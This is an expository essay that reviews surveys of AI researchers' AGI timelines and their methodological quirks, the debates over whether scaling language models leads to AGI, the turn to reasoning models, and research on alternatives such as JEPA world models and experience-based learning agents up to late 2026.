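Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to some differences that may matter. The FAOL question came after several others about jobs. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen, before giving a date for all occupations. Somebody who has just thought about the job hardest to automate is likely to give a late date, whereas somebody who reads "every task" without this preparation may picture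 typical tasks, although the definition includes the hardest ones too.

The FAOL question also lacked the assumption that science would continue undisturbed, but this probably explains little of the 69-year gap. A delay that long would require many respondents to expect a disaster, and nothing else in the survey suggests that they did.

Respondents may also take "full automation of labor" to mean an economy in which nobody works, which would take far longer to reach than building the machines. The instruction to consider only feasibility should prevent this, but it is easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question excludes deployment. Machine learning researchers answering a fifteen-minute survey could misread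 the question in the same way as these forecasting specialists.

Grace and colleagues also gauged researchers' beliefs indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. If someone has worked on speech recognition for ten years and thinks the field has covered a third of the distance in that time, the rest would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL.

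This supports the HLMI date less than it seems. HLMI requires machines to master *every* area, so its date depends on the slowest one, and the median gives little information about that area. The calculation also assumes constant speed, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said the first half.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers is a reason to distrust any claim that gives a single year for when "experts" expect AGI. The Effective Altruism Forum post discussed earlier, which put most experts' dates closer to 50 or 100 years away than to 5 or 10, fits the FAOL answers from 2023. But the HLMI answers from the same survey, at 24 years, are closer to 10 than to 50. If AGI arrives in 2050, people could cite the same paper to argue either that AI researchers were about right or that they were two generations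 too late.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would be until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing (the *fixed-probabilities* form). The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years (the *fixed-years* form) (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

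The fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while the fixed-years group gave it a 50% chance within 34. The fixed-years form produced later dates in 2016 and 2022 as well. A person with settled views would give consistent answers on both forms. For example, someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance within 20 years should write "20 years" when asked how long it will take to reach a 50% chance, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years.

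One plausible reason is that the fixed-probabilities form presupposes that HLMI will become likely at some point, so respondents can only say when. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that it never happens cannot name a year by which it is 90% likely, but can enter a low probability in the fixed-years form. The fixed-years form also specifies 10, 20 and 40 years, and respondents may treat a small probability as the natural answer for the nearest one. Neither form is obviously right, so AI Impacts uses both and combines the results.

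The 17-year difference between the forms is larger than the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023. The forms don't explain the drop, though, because AI Impacts used the same two in both years. Grace and colleagues also tested the change within the fixed-probabilities group alone and found that it was very unlikely to be due to chance. Even the slower, fixed-years group in 2023 gave an earlier forecast than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers changed their minds than of which year they expect.

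### From three numbers to one date

Nobody in the survey necessarily said "2047". Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts turned these into a date in two steps:

1. It fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs.
2. It averaged all the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

The curves are gamma distributions, a standard family for waiting times. Two numbers determine each curve. The *shape* controls whether the chance starts rising immediately or after a delay, and the *scale* stretches the curve over more or fewer years.

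Take an invented respondent, Ana, who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. A gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 15 years fits her very well. On this curve, the chance that HLMI arrives within *t* years is

1 − (1 + *t*/15) × e^(−*t*/15)

which comes to 10% at 8 years, 50% at 25 and 91% at 60. The curve also supplies answers that Ana never gave. It implies a 14% chance within 10 years, 38% within 20 and 75% within 40, which is what she ought to have written on the fixed-years form.

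Ana's curve only fills in the space between her answers, but the curve for a more skeptical respondent has to extend far beyond them. Suppose Ben, on the fixed-years form, gives a 5% chance within 40 years and close to nothing for the earlier dates. Gamma curves with shape 1 and shape 2 can both pass through 5% at 40 years, and they differ by only about one percentage point at 10 and 20 years, so Ben's answers hardly distinguish them. But the shape 1 curve reaches 50% after about 540 years, and the shape 2 curve after about 190. Every gamma curve also eventually climbs to 100%, so if Ben thinks HLMI may well be impossible, the method cannot record that.

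This problem is worse for FAOL. The combined date of 2116 is 93 years after the survey and decades beyond the last year on the fixed-years form. For the half of respondents who answered that form, any estimate for 2116 comes from the assumed shape of the curves.

The averaging involves a choice as well. Put Ana together with two more skeptical invented colleagues, Carl and Dora, whose curves have the same shape but reach 50% after about 101 and 151 years:

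| Years after the survey | Ana | Carl | Dora | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 7% | 3% | 20% |
| 74 | 96% | 35% | 20% | 50% |
| 101 | 99% | 50% | 31% | 60% |

The average reaches 50% after 74 years because Ana's near-certainty raises it. An analyst who took the middle answer at each date would end up with Carl's answers and report 101 years. The two methods give dates 27 years apart from the same set of answers. In a group with many optimists and a few extreme skeptics, the average would give the later date.

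Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 answers. He pooled the HLMI and FAOL questions, on the grounds that both are about automating all human work, and described the median respondent instead of the average curve. In his analysis, the median respondent gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 50% chance by 2047 comes from the same survey. The two summaries differ partly because his includes the FAOL answers, which give later dates, and partly because he used a median instead of an average.

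He also shows how widely the respondents disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. The combined forecast had a narrower margin of error in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, but Grace and colleagues explain that this is only because more people took part. The larger sample let them measure the average opinion more precisely, but individual opinions stayed as far apart as before.

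Reporting the HLMI and FAOL results separately, with their definitions, is clumsier but more honest than pooling them, because averaging contradictory answers doesn't resolve the contradiction. Pooling seems sensible if one has to give a single answer, since nobody knows which wording gets closer to researchers' real views.

### Who answered, and whether they can forecast

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published at the six venues in the previous year. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%). About 1,600 of the addresses did not work, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) answered at least one question. AI Impacts offered everyone $50 after a pilot study that compared 1,003 people who were offered payment with 1,003 who were not.

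Critics have called the response rate low. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the rate is normal or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate for mailing lists of more than 20,000 was only about 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers, similar in size, got 4%. This is a fair defense of the effort AI Impacts made, but we still don't know what the 85% who didn't respond would have said.

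AI Impacts addressed that question more directly by looking up details of people who had not responded and comparing them with those who had. Authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and women were 66% as likely. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely, and they expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. If this group had taken part at the average rate, the survey would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

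A more common suspicion is that people who worry about AI taking over are keener to answer, and that they expect powerful AI soon. AI Impacts kept its invitation vague, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions. Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably overrepresented, but only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. That is too few to account for the result, because even if all of them had been certain of HLMI by 2047, the other respondents would still have to give it an average probability of 44% for the overall average to reach 50%.

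Most of the published checks concern the answers about risk, though. Grace shows that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad stays at 5% among people who have hardly thought about the subject. Such checks would not detect a bias in the timeline answers if researchers who are excited about AI, but not frightened by it, are more willing to spend 15 minutes on questions about its future and also expect advanced AI sooner.

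For the redirection argument, who was invited may matter more than who replied. People who publish at NeurIPS and ICML mostly work with the methods that currently dominate. They are well placed to judge how far these methods will go, but they may know less about approaches that few of their colleagues use. In 2023, AI Impacts widened the pool to venues such as AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a broader range of AI, and respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. That is mildly reassuring, but the pool was still limited to people who publish in AI, so most neuroscientists with ideas about how the brain learns, for example, would not have been invited.

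The remaining criticism is that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert at predicting it. The people who ran the surveys agree. Grace and colleagues call their respondents "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and Grace writes that the predictions vary so much that individual ones must, on average, be fairly inaccurate. She defends asking anyway because governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than what decision-makers would otherwise assume. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that call for closer study.

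Averaging can make a group more accurate than its members by cancelling out errors in different directions. But AI researchers read the same papers and use the same chatbots, so many of their errors probably point the same way. After they all saw ChatGPT, their combined date for HLMI moved by 13 years. A large group also gave a median date of 2054 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which already looks nearly three decades too late.

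## Doubts about scaling language models, 2018 to 2025

The surveys of AI researchers were mostly about when machines would match people, and much less about whether those machines would be LLMs. A few prominent scientists argued about the second question separately, largely on blogs, podcasts and social media. They all doubted that making LLMs bigger would lead to AGI, but their reasons differed and sometimes contradicted each other.

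### Why people expected scaling to work

Before the 2020s, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most researchers tried to advance AI by changing the design of their networks. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, changed many minds. It was over ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and in *The Scaling Hypothesis* Gwern expressed surprise that the benefits of size had not run out.

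That year OpenAI researchers also measured how a model's *loss*, a score for how badly it predicts the next word, falls as developers use more computing power to train it. They found roughly this relationship:

loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much (2²⁰). The curve was smooth, so a lab could estimate a bigger model's loss before paying to train it. But each further improvement required far more computing power than the last, and a model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do.

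### Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 2018 that deep learning will not reach AGI without other techniques. His main objection to LLMs is that they continue patterns in text without a model of the world. To show this, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote puzzles that a child could answer. GPT-2, released in 2019, gave five as the total of two trophies and one more. GPT-3 was given a story about someone who drinks cranberry juice mixed with a little grape juice, and its continuation said that the drinker was dead.

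In *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander tried the same puzzles on a newer version of GPT-3. It solved five to seven of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked, and he gave it 4.5 out of 6 on puzzles that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar puzzles, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples. He argued that puzzles the next model solves are not evidence that LLMs lack something essential, but he did not claim to have refuted Marcus.

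In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus passed on a good objection from Davis. Alexander had retested only the puzzles that the old models failed, so he could not have noticed any that the old models solved and the new one failed. LLMs answer partly at random. If a model solves each puzzle half the time, retesting it on only the puzzles it failed will make it seem to have improved from 0% to 50%. When Davis ran the full set of GPT-3 puzzles, he found a smaller improvement and some backsliding.

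But Marcus conceded that the models were getting better, so the main disagreement was about what the improvement meant. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander noted that GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, while the human brain has something like 100 trillion, by an estimate he called irresponsible. He argued that even if GPT-3 reasoned badly and GPT-2 reasoned worse, that hardly showed that a brain-sized network, a thousand times larger than GPT-3, would fail. He suspected that people also build their models of the world out of layers of pattern-matching, though he was close to 50-50 on this.

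Alexander then offered five predictions. He gave a 40% chance that the first AGI would descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 without another paradigm shift. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, putting the chance that AI needed a shift at 90% and the chance that it needed symbolic methods at 80%. So both men thought a new paradigm was more likely than not, although readers remember the exchange as a fight over whether scaling works.

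Marcus also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if "GPT-10" could follow whole novels and films, provided it was just like GPT-3 but bigger. He will probably not be held to this, because the labs did more than make GPT-3 bigger. They also added new kinds of training and gave models images, search engines and programs to run. Marcus says that using an LLM as one component of a larger system with a separate memory for facts would be a paradigm shift. In his prediction, Alexander did not count adding sensors, actuators or longer inputs as a paradigm shift. Both could therefore claim that a chatbot that takes notes and runs its own code had proved them right.

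### Predictions with deadlines

Alexander's exchange with Marcus began with image generators. A reader called Vitor thought that they failed at complicated requests because they lacked a model of the world, and bet that they would still fail in three years. Alexander claimed victory too early, in 2022, but won in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. He had expected the winning model to be a lot bigger than the image generator of 2022 "but otherwise basically no different", whereas OpenAI had changed the method. The older system started from random noise and gradually cleaned it up into a picture, while GPT-4o produced pictures piece by piece, much as an LLM produces text. Vitor was wrong about the date, but the result does not show that scaling alone would have been enough.

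Marcus has done better with forecasts about AGI as a whole. In 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Marcus would have won by most definitions, since even GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored far below a well-educated adult on the Hendrycks test.

Two other challenges have later deadlines. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, set five tests for AGI by 2029, of which an AI had to pass at least three:

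- explain what is going on in a film;
- answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text;
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- translate any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk never replied. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, agreed to a bet with Marcus. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* drops the kitchen task, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics, and adds harder ones. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. Brundage pays $20,000 if he loses and receives $2,000 if he wins, so he needs about a 91% chance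 of winning to break even.

The bettors describe four of the ten tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring an expert and four as at the limits of human ability. An AI that completed only the adult and expert tasks would score six, and Brundage would lose, so the bet is a harder test than most definitions of AGI. In an early snapshot of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on the site also gave a 96% chance that, before 2030, AI would achieve more than two of the milestones in a bet Marcus had offered Musk, which would have lost Marcus that bet if Musk had taken it.

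### Other reasons for doubt

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought text left out most of what people know about the physical world. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when somebody pushes it. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. Text evidently contains more about tables than he thought, although a correct answer doesn't show that a machine could clear a real table.

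LeCun also had a mathematical argument, which he presented in talks from 2023. An LLM writes one word (or part of a word) at a time and builds on what it has already written. If each word has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* words is right with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per word, a 1,000-word answer is right only 37% of the time, and a 10,000-word answer almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but the word "irrecoverably" assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes. A model that corrects nine out of ten has an effective error rate of one in ten thousand, and its 1,000-word answers are right 90% of the time. LeCun's formula describes a real weakness of early LLMs, but it does not set a limit on later ones, which developers trained to check their work.

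Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), came to doubt LLMs for reasons that fit poorly with the other skeptics' views. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Supporters of scaling often quote it. But by 2025 Sutton considered LLMs a dead end because they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. On his view, training on human text is another way of relying on human knowledge. Marcus wants to add explicit rules to neural networks, which Sutton told Nature is "probably a mistake", in an article that Scientific American republished as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. If LLMs fail, at least one of the two will have been wrong about the reason, and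 researchers who left LLMs could not follow both.

Chollet objected that LLMs mostly retrieve and recombine patterns they have memorized and cannot adapt to problems that are really new. In 2019 he published the first version of ARC, a set of small colored-grid puzzles, to measure that ability. For five years the results supported him. GPT-3 scored zero, and about four years later GPT-4o scored around 5%.

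Ilya Sutskever's doubts carried particular weight because, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he had done as much as anyone to make scaling the standard method. In a talk in December 2024 he said that *pre-training*, the stage in which an LLM learns to predict text, would end in its present form because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to learn from. A year later he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, now with big computers. He thought LLMs still generalized much worse than people, but he expected that in 5 to 20 years a system would learn as well as a human. He is a clear example of someone who doubts the method but expects AGI early, although he had a commercial interest in saying this because he had by then founded a company to look for another method.

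In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) thought that if scaling continued to work, AI able to automate most cognitive work could arrive by 2040 or much sooner. If it did not, he thought AGI would take much longer.

### The slowdown of late 2024 and the turn to reasoning

By the end of 2024 many people thought that the plateau had arrived. Willison (2024) summarized *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl. According to his summary, no lab had made a convincing leap since GPT-4, and the new conventional wisdom was that scaling up models was over and "inference scaling" would replace it. Inference is what a trained model does when it answers a question.

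An LLM performs about the same amount of computation for every word it writes, so if it has to answer immediately, a hard problem gets no more computation than an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation and lets it refer back to its earlier results. Users discovered in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question often helped, but it did not always work. Davis asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and the model reasoned step by step to an answer of nine months.

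OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason in this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for a similar model, R1, in January 2025. The core of the training is a loop:

1. The model makes several long attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a math problem with a known solution or code with tests.
2. The program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
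3. Training compares each reward with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successful ones score +0.75 and the others −0.25.
4. Training then makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and the steps in below-average ones less likely.

This training loop does not require people to write example solutions. DeepSeek first applied it to a model that had only been pre-trained, and the model's success rate on a difficult American high-school math competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. During training, the model's attempts grew longer, and it began to go back and check earlier steps without having been shown examples of this. Developers can also use more computing power after training by having the model attempt the same problem many times and taking the most common answer, which raised the DeepSeek model's score to 86.7%.

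The strongest evidence that this was a new direction came from Chollet's puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7% on ARC within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. He also argued that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to these scores, and that o3 therefore vindicated his view that progress needed new ideas. His argument has some merit, because reasoning models learn from success and failure as well as from human text. This partly answers Sutton's objection too, and means the models can in principle find solutions that no person has written down.

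There is also a good case that reasoning models were more of the same. They were still transformers pre-trained on text, and they ran on the same chips. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and labs already used a form of it to make chatbots follow instructions. Much of the gain still came from more computing power, because the models thought for longer, which made every answer more expensive. Part of this extra expense is temporary, because developers can train the next model on the best of the long answers. On Alexander's tree of paradigms, reasoning models would be a small offshoot of the LLM branch.

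When one way of improving models seemed to weaken, the labs had a new method almost ready, moved to it within months and kept their investors. This supports premises 2 and 3 of the redirection argument when the new method reuses nearly everything the labs already own. It is much weaker evidence about a method that would make their models, data and engineers' experience obsolete. People who declared the end of scaling in late 2024 were describing pre-training, and the models kept improving by other means, so claims of a plateau need careful interpretation.

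### The AAAI survey of March 2025

A few months into this change, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body, published a report by 24 experienced researchers together with a survey of its community. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research (AAAI 2025). About 20% were students, and a little over half were in North America.

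Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports the best-known result, that 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to be "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Because the question was about a method rather than a date, somebody who expects a better method next year would give the same answer as somebody who thinks AGI is centuries away. The result therefore doesn't support late dates. If anything, it suggests that many researchers, like some of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, already allow for a change of method when they estimate dates.

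The question was also broader than the usual summary, that researchers think LLMs won't reach AGI, because it covered every current approach. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether reasoning models counted as current. They also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76% is probably a share of those who chose the AGI questions, although news reports describe it as a share of all 475 respondents.

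Respondents wanted a more varied field. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, and about 77% rated combining learning with reasoning as very important. Three quarters of those who answered on embodied AI agreed that having a body matters for the future of AI research, though only 35% thought artificial evolution was a promising way to achieve embodied AI. The panel remarked that formal reasoning with guaranteed correctness was much less fashionable than generative AI.

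Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports that 79% of respondents saw a mismatch between public perceptions of AI and reality. It says 90% thought the mismatch was hindering research, and 74% of those said hype was driving the field's directions. Stuart Russell, a contributor to the report, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him without a comparable effort to understand the models, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems, and that perceptions lagged the technology by a year or two. If he was right, some of the 76% were judging outdated models.

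The panel named specific weaknesses, which The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists as long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. LLMs had made the least progress on continual learning, as GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory showed later that year. They also remained unreliable. Brookings describes an OpenAI model from early 2025 that made up answers 37% of the time in one test. That was an improvement on GPT-4o's rate of nearly 60%, but OpenAI's newest reasoning models did worse than their predecessors.

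Van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, points out that 77% of the researchers surveyed prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. This was not opposition to AGI research, since 70% opposed pausing it until safety mechanisms were in place. But it suggests that if LLMs failed, many of the researchers who had been working on them would not look for a new route to AGI.

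### Did language models crowd out the alternatives?

Researchers were worried about one method monopolizing AI research well before ChatGPT. An MIT Technology Review analysis of research papers shows that machine learning once included many competing methods, such as Bayesian networks, support vector machines and evolutionary algorithms. Neural networks then overtook all of them. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the effect on the diversity of research. They sorted AI papers into topics by their text and calculated how evenly the papers were spread across them. They found that diversity had stagnated in recent years, even though the field was growing quickly. Companies' research was less varied than that of universities but more influential, and it concentrated on deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing power.

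Klinger and colleagues feared that the field would lock itself into one technology too early, partly because of what Sara Hooker, then at Google, called the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better. Her main example is neural networks, which became practical, after a long delay, when researchers began using graphics chips that companies had developed for video games. Since then, companies have increasingly designed chips for neural networks, which makes it harder for other ideas to compete.

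The enormous computing power that labs have built up for LLMs, which is part of the argument for redirection, would speed up a new method only if the method ran well on the same chips. A method that needed long chains of small, irregular steps might gain little.

Still, the number of people working on alternatives can grow even when diversity stagnates. For example, if a field grew from 1,000 researchers to 5,000 while the share outside deep learning fell from 40% to 10%, the number working on alternatives would rise from 400 to 500. Klinger's data also end before ChatGPT, so they show the dominance of deep learning in general, not of LLMs. At least one alternative has grown. Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland found a surge from around 2021 in papers on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

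Chollet's claim that OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years goes further than this evidence supports. It assumes that LLMs drew away people who would otherwise have made important discoveries, and that this loss outweighed what LLMs contributed. The money that LLMs attracted also paid for chips, software and the training of a generation of researchers, some of whom now work on other methods. His complaint about secrecy is better supported, because OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1. But DeepSeek released a working method about four months later, so in that case the secrecy delayed other researchers by months.

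The results on François Chollet's own ARC puzzles are the hardest evidence for him to explain. He and his partners set up the ARC Prize to draw researchers away from LLMs, but the first system to pass its 85% mark was OpenAI's o3, which was built on an LLM and exceeded the contest's cost limit.

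## Research on alternatives to language models, 2025 and 2026

LeCun, Sutton and Chollet have started companies to pursue the methods they prefer to LLMs. So has David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. Most of these companies are less than two years old and have published little, so much of the evidence about their methods comes from their founders' earlier research or from other teams.

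### World models and joint-embedding prediction

A *world model* predicts how an environment will change, usually after a particular action. A robot with a good world model could test a movement in the model before making it. LLMs learn about the physical world mostly from text and pictures, which LeCun thinks is not enough.

A simple way to build a world model is to train a network to predict the next frame of a video, much as an LLM predicts the next word. This is harder with video because the possible next frames can't all be listed, while an LLM can assign a probability to every entry in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 words and word parts. A model that must predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on details such as fluttering leaves, and when several next frames are plausible, it may average them into a blur.

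LeCun's answer, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts a summary of the missing part of a video instead of the pixels:

1. An encoder *f* turns the visible part of the video, *x*, into a list of numbers called a representation.
2. A second encoder, *f′*, does the same for the hidden part, *y*.
3. A predictor *g* guesses the second representation from the first, and training reduces the error.

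loss = ‖ *g*(*f*(*x*)) − *f′*(*y*) ‖²

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared differences between the prediction and the target. The encoders determine what goes into the summary, so they can leave out the leaves, but they can also leave out everything else. If both encoders output the number 7 for every video, the prediction is always correct and the loss is zero, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this *collapse*. It cannot happen when the target is a word or a pixel, because the data determine the right answer.

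Meta's JEPA models avoid collapse by training only *f* directly. The weights of *f′* are a slow-moving average of *f*'s, which keeps the target from moving quickly toward the prediction. This works in practice but is not guaranteed to. Other versions add a penalty for representations that vary too little. For example, the penalty can be the amount by which the standard deviation of each number, across many videos, falls short of 1. An encoder that always outputs 7 has a standard deviation of zero and receives the full penalty. In November 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun published LeJEPA, which pushes the representations toward a bell-shaped distribution. They proved that this shape is the best target when the tasks the representations will serve are not known in advance.

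The clearest comparison with LLMs comes from a February 2025 study in which Meta researchers showed models pairs of videos. One video in each pair showed something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On one benchmark, a JEPA model picked out the impossible video 98% of the time, while LLMs that accept video and models trained to predict pixels did little better than guessing. Four months later, Meta released a harder version of the benchmark. People were almost always right on it, but most models, including the newest JEPA model, scored close to 50%.

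That newer model, V-JEPA 2, learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, the robot encodes a picture of the goal, tries out many sequences of actions in the model, carries out the first step of the sequence that ends closest to the goal, and plans again. Robots using V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, in labs that weren't in its training data. Planning each action took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes using an NVIDIA world model that generates video, so leaving out the pixels saves a lot of computation. Google took a different approach the same year with Gemini Robotics, which trains an LLM to output movements.

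LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after roughly 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, had raised $1.03 billion by June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). According to the same article, papers that LeCun's circle released in late May gave the JEPA training target a firmer mathematical basis but found current models still brittle. In September an AMI vice president said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story.

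Other world-model companies generate what they predict. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, makes three-dimensional scenes that users can explore. In September 2026 World Labs (2026) announced it was joining the chipmaker AMD, partly to get "closer to the hardware". Odyssey, which simulates the physical world, raised €267 million in June from Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD, among others, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). These companies offer an alternative to LLMs but still rely on generative AI, so they might stall if generative AI as a whole did. JEPA would be better placed because it does not generate anything.

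### Agents that learn from experience

A JEPA model learns mostly by watching. Sutton and Silver want agents that learn by acting, a program they set out in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Sutton's best-known contribution is temporal-difference learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate, *V*, of the total reward it can expect from its current situation and corrects the estimate after every step:

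*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + α × [*r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has received, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose an agent estimates that its rewards will total 10, then acts, receives 1 and estimates that 8 more will follow. With γ at 0.9, the step was worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the first estimate was 1.8 too high. With α at 0.1, the agent lowers it to 9.82. The agent needs no human examples and can discard each experience after making the correction. Reasoning models such as R1 also learn from rewards, but their developers prepare the problems and automatic checks in advance, and the learning stops before anyone uses the model.

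Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, was incorporated in November 2025. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first round ever in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Four of the six new "cofounders" came from Google DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar also illustrates the main difficulty, which is the amount of practice needed. DeepMind said that each version played up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft, which is possible in a simulator but not in a kitchen or an office.

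One of the new cofounders, Junhyuk Oh, was a lead author of a 2025 Nature paper in this line of work. His team at DeepMind had a large population of agents play many games and searched for the learning rule that worked best, instead of writing one by hand. The paper reports that the rule beat every existing one on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also did well on games not used in the search.

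ARC-AGI-3 is a fairer test than Atari for comparing LLMs with other systems, because both have to learn by exploring. The system sees a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the objects, the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions it takes with the number people needed on their first try, and 100% means matching people on every level of every game. A 2025 preview contest, which used a different set of games, was won by a small network that learned during play which actions changed the screen. It scored 12.58%.

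In spring 2026, two leading LLMs were still below 1%, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported. They improved very quickly after that:

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Reasoning carried over between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
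| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

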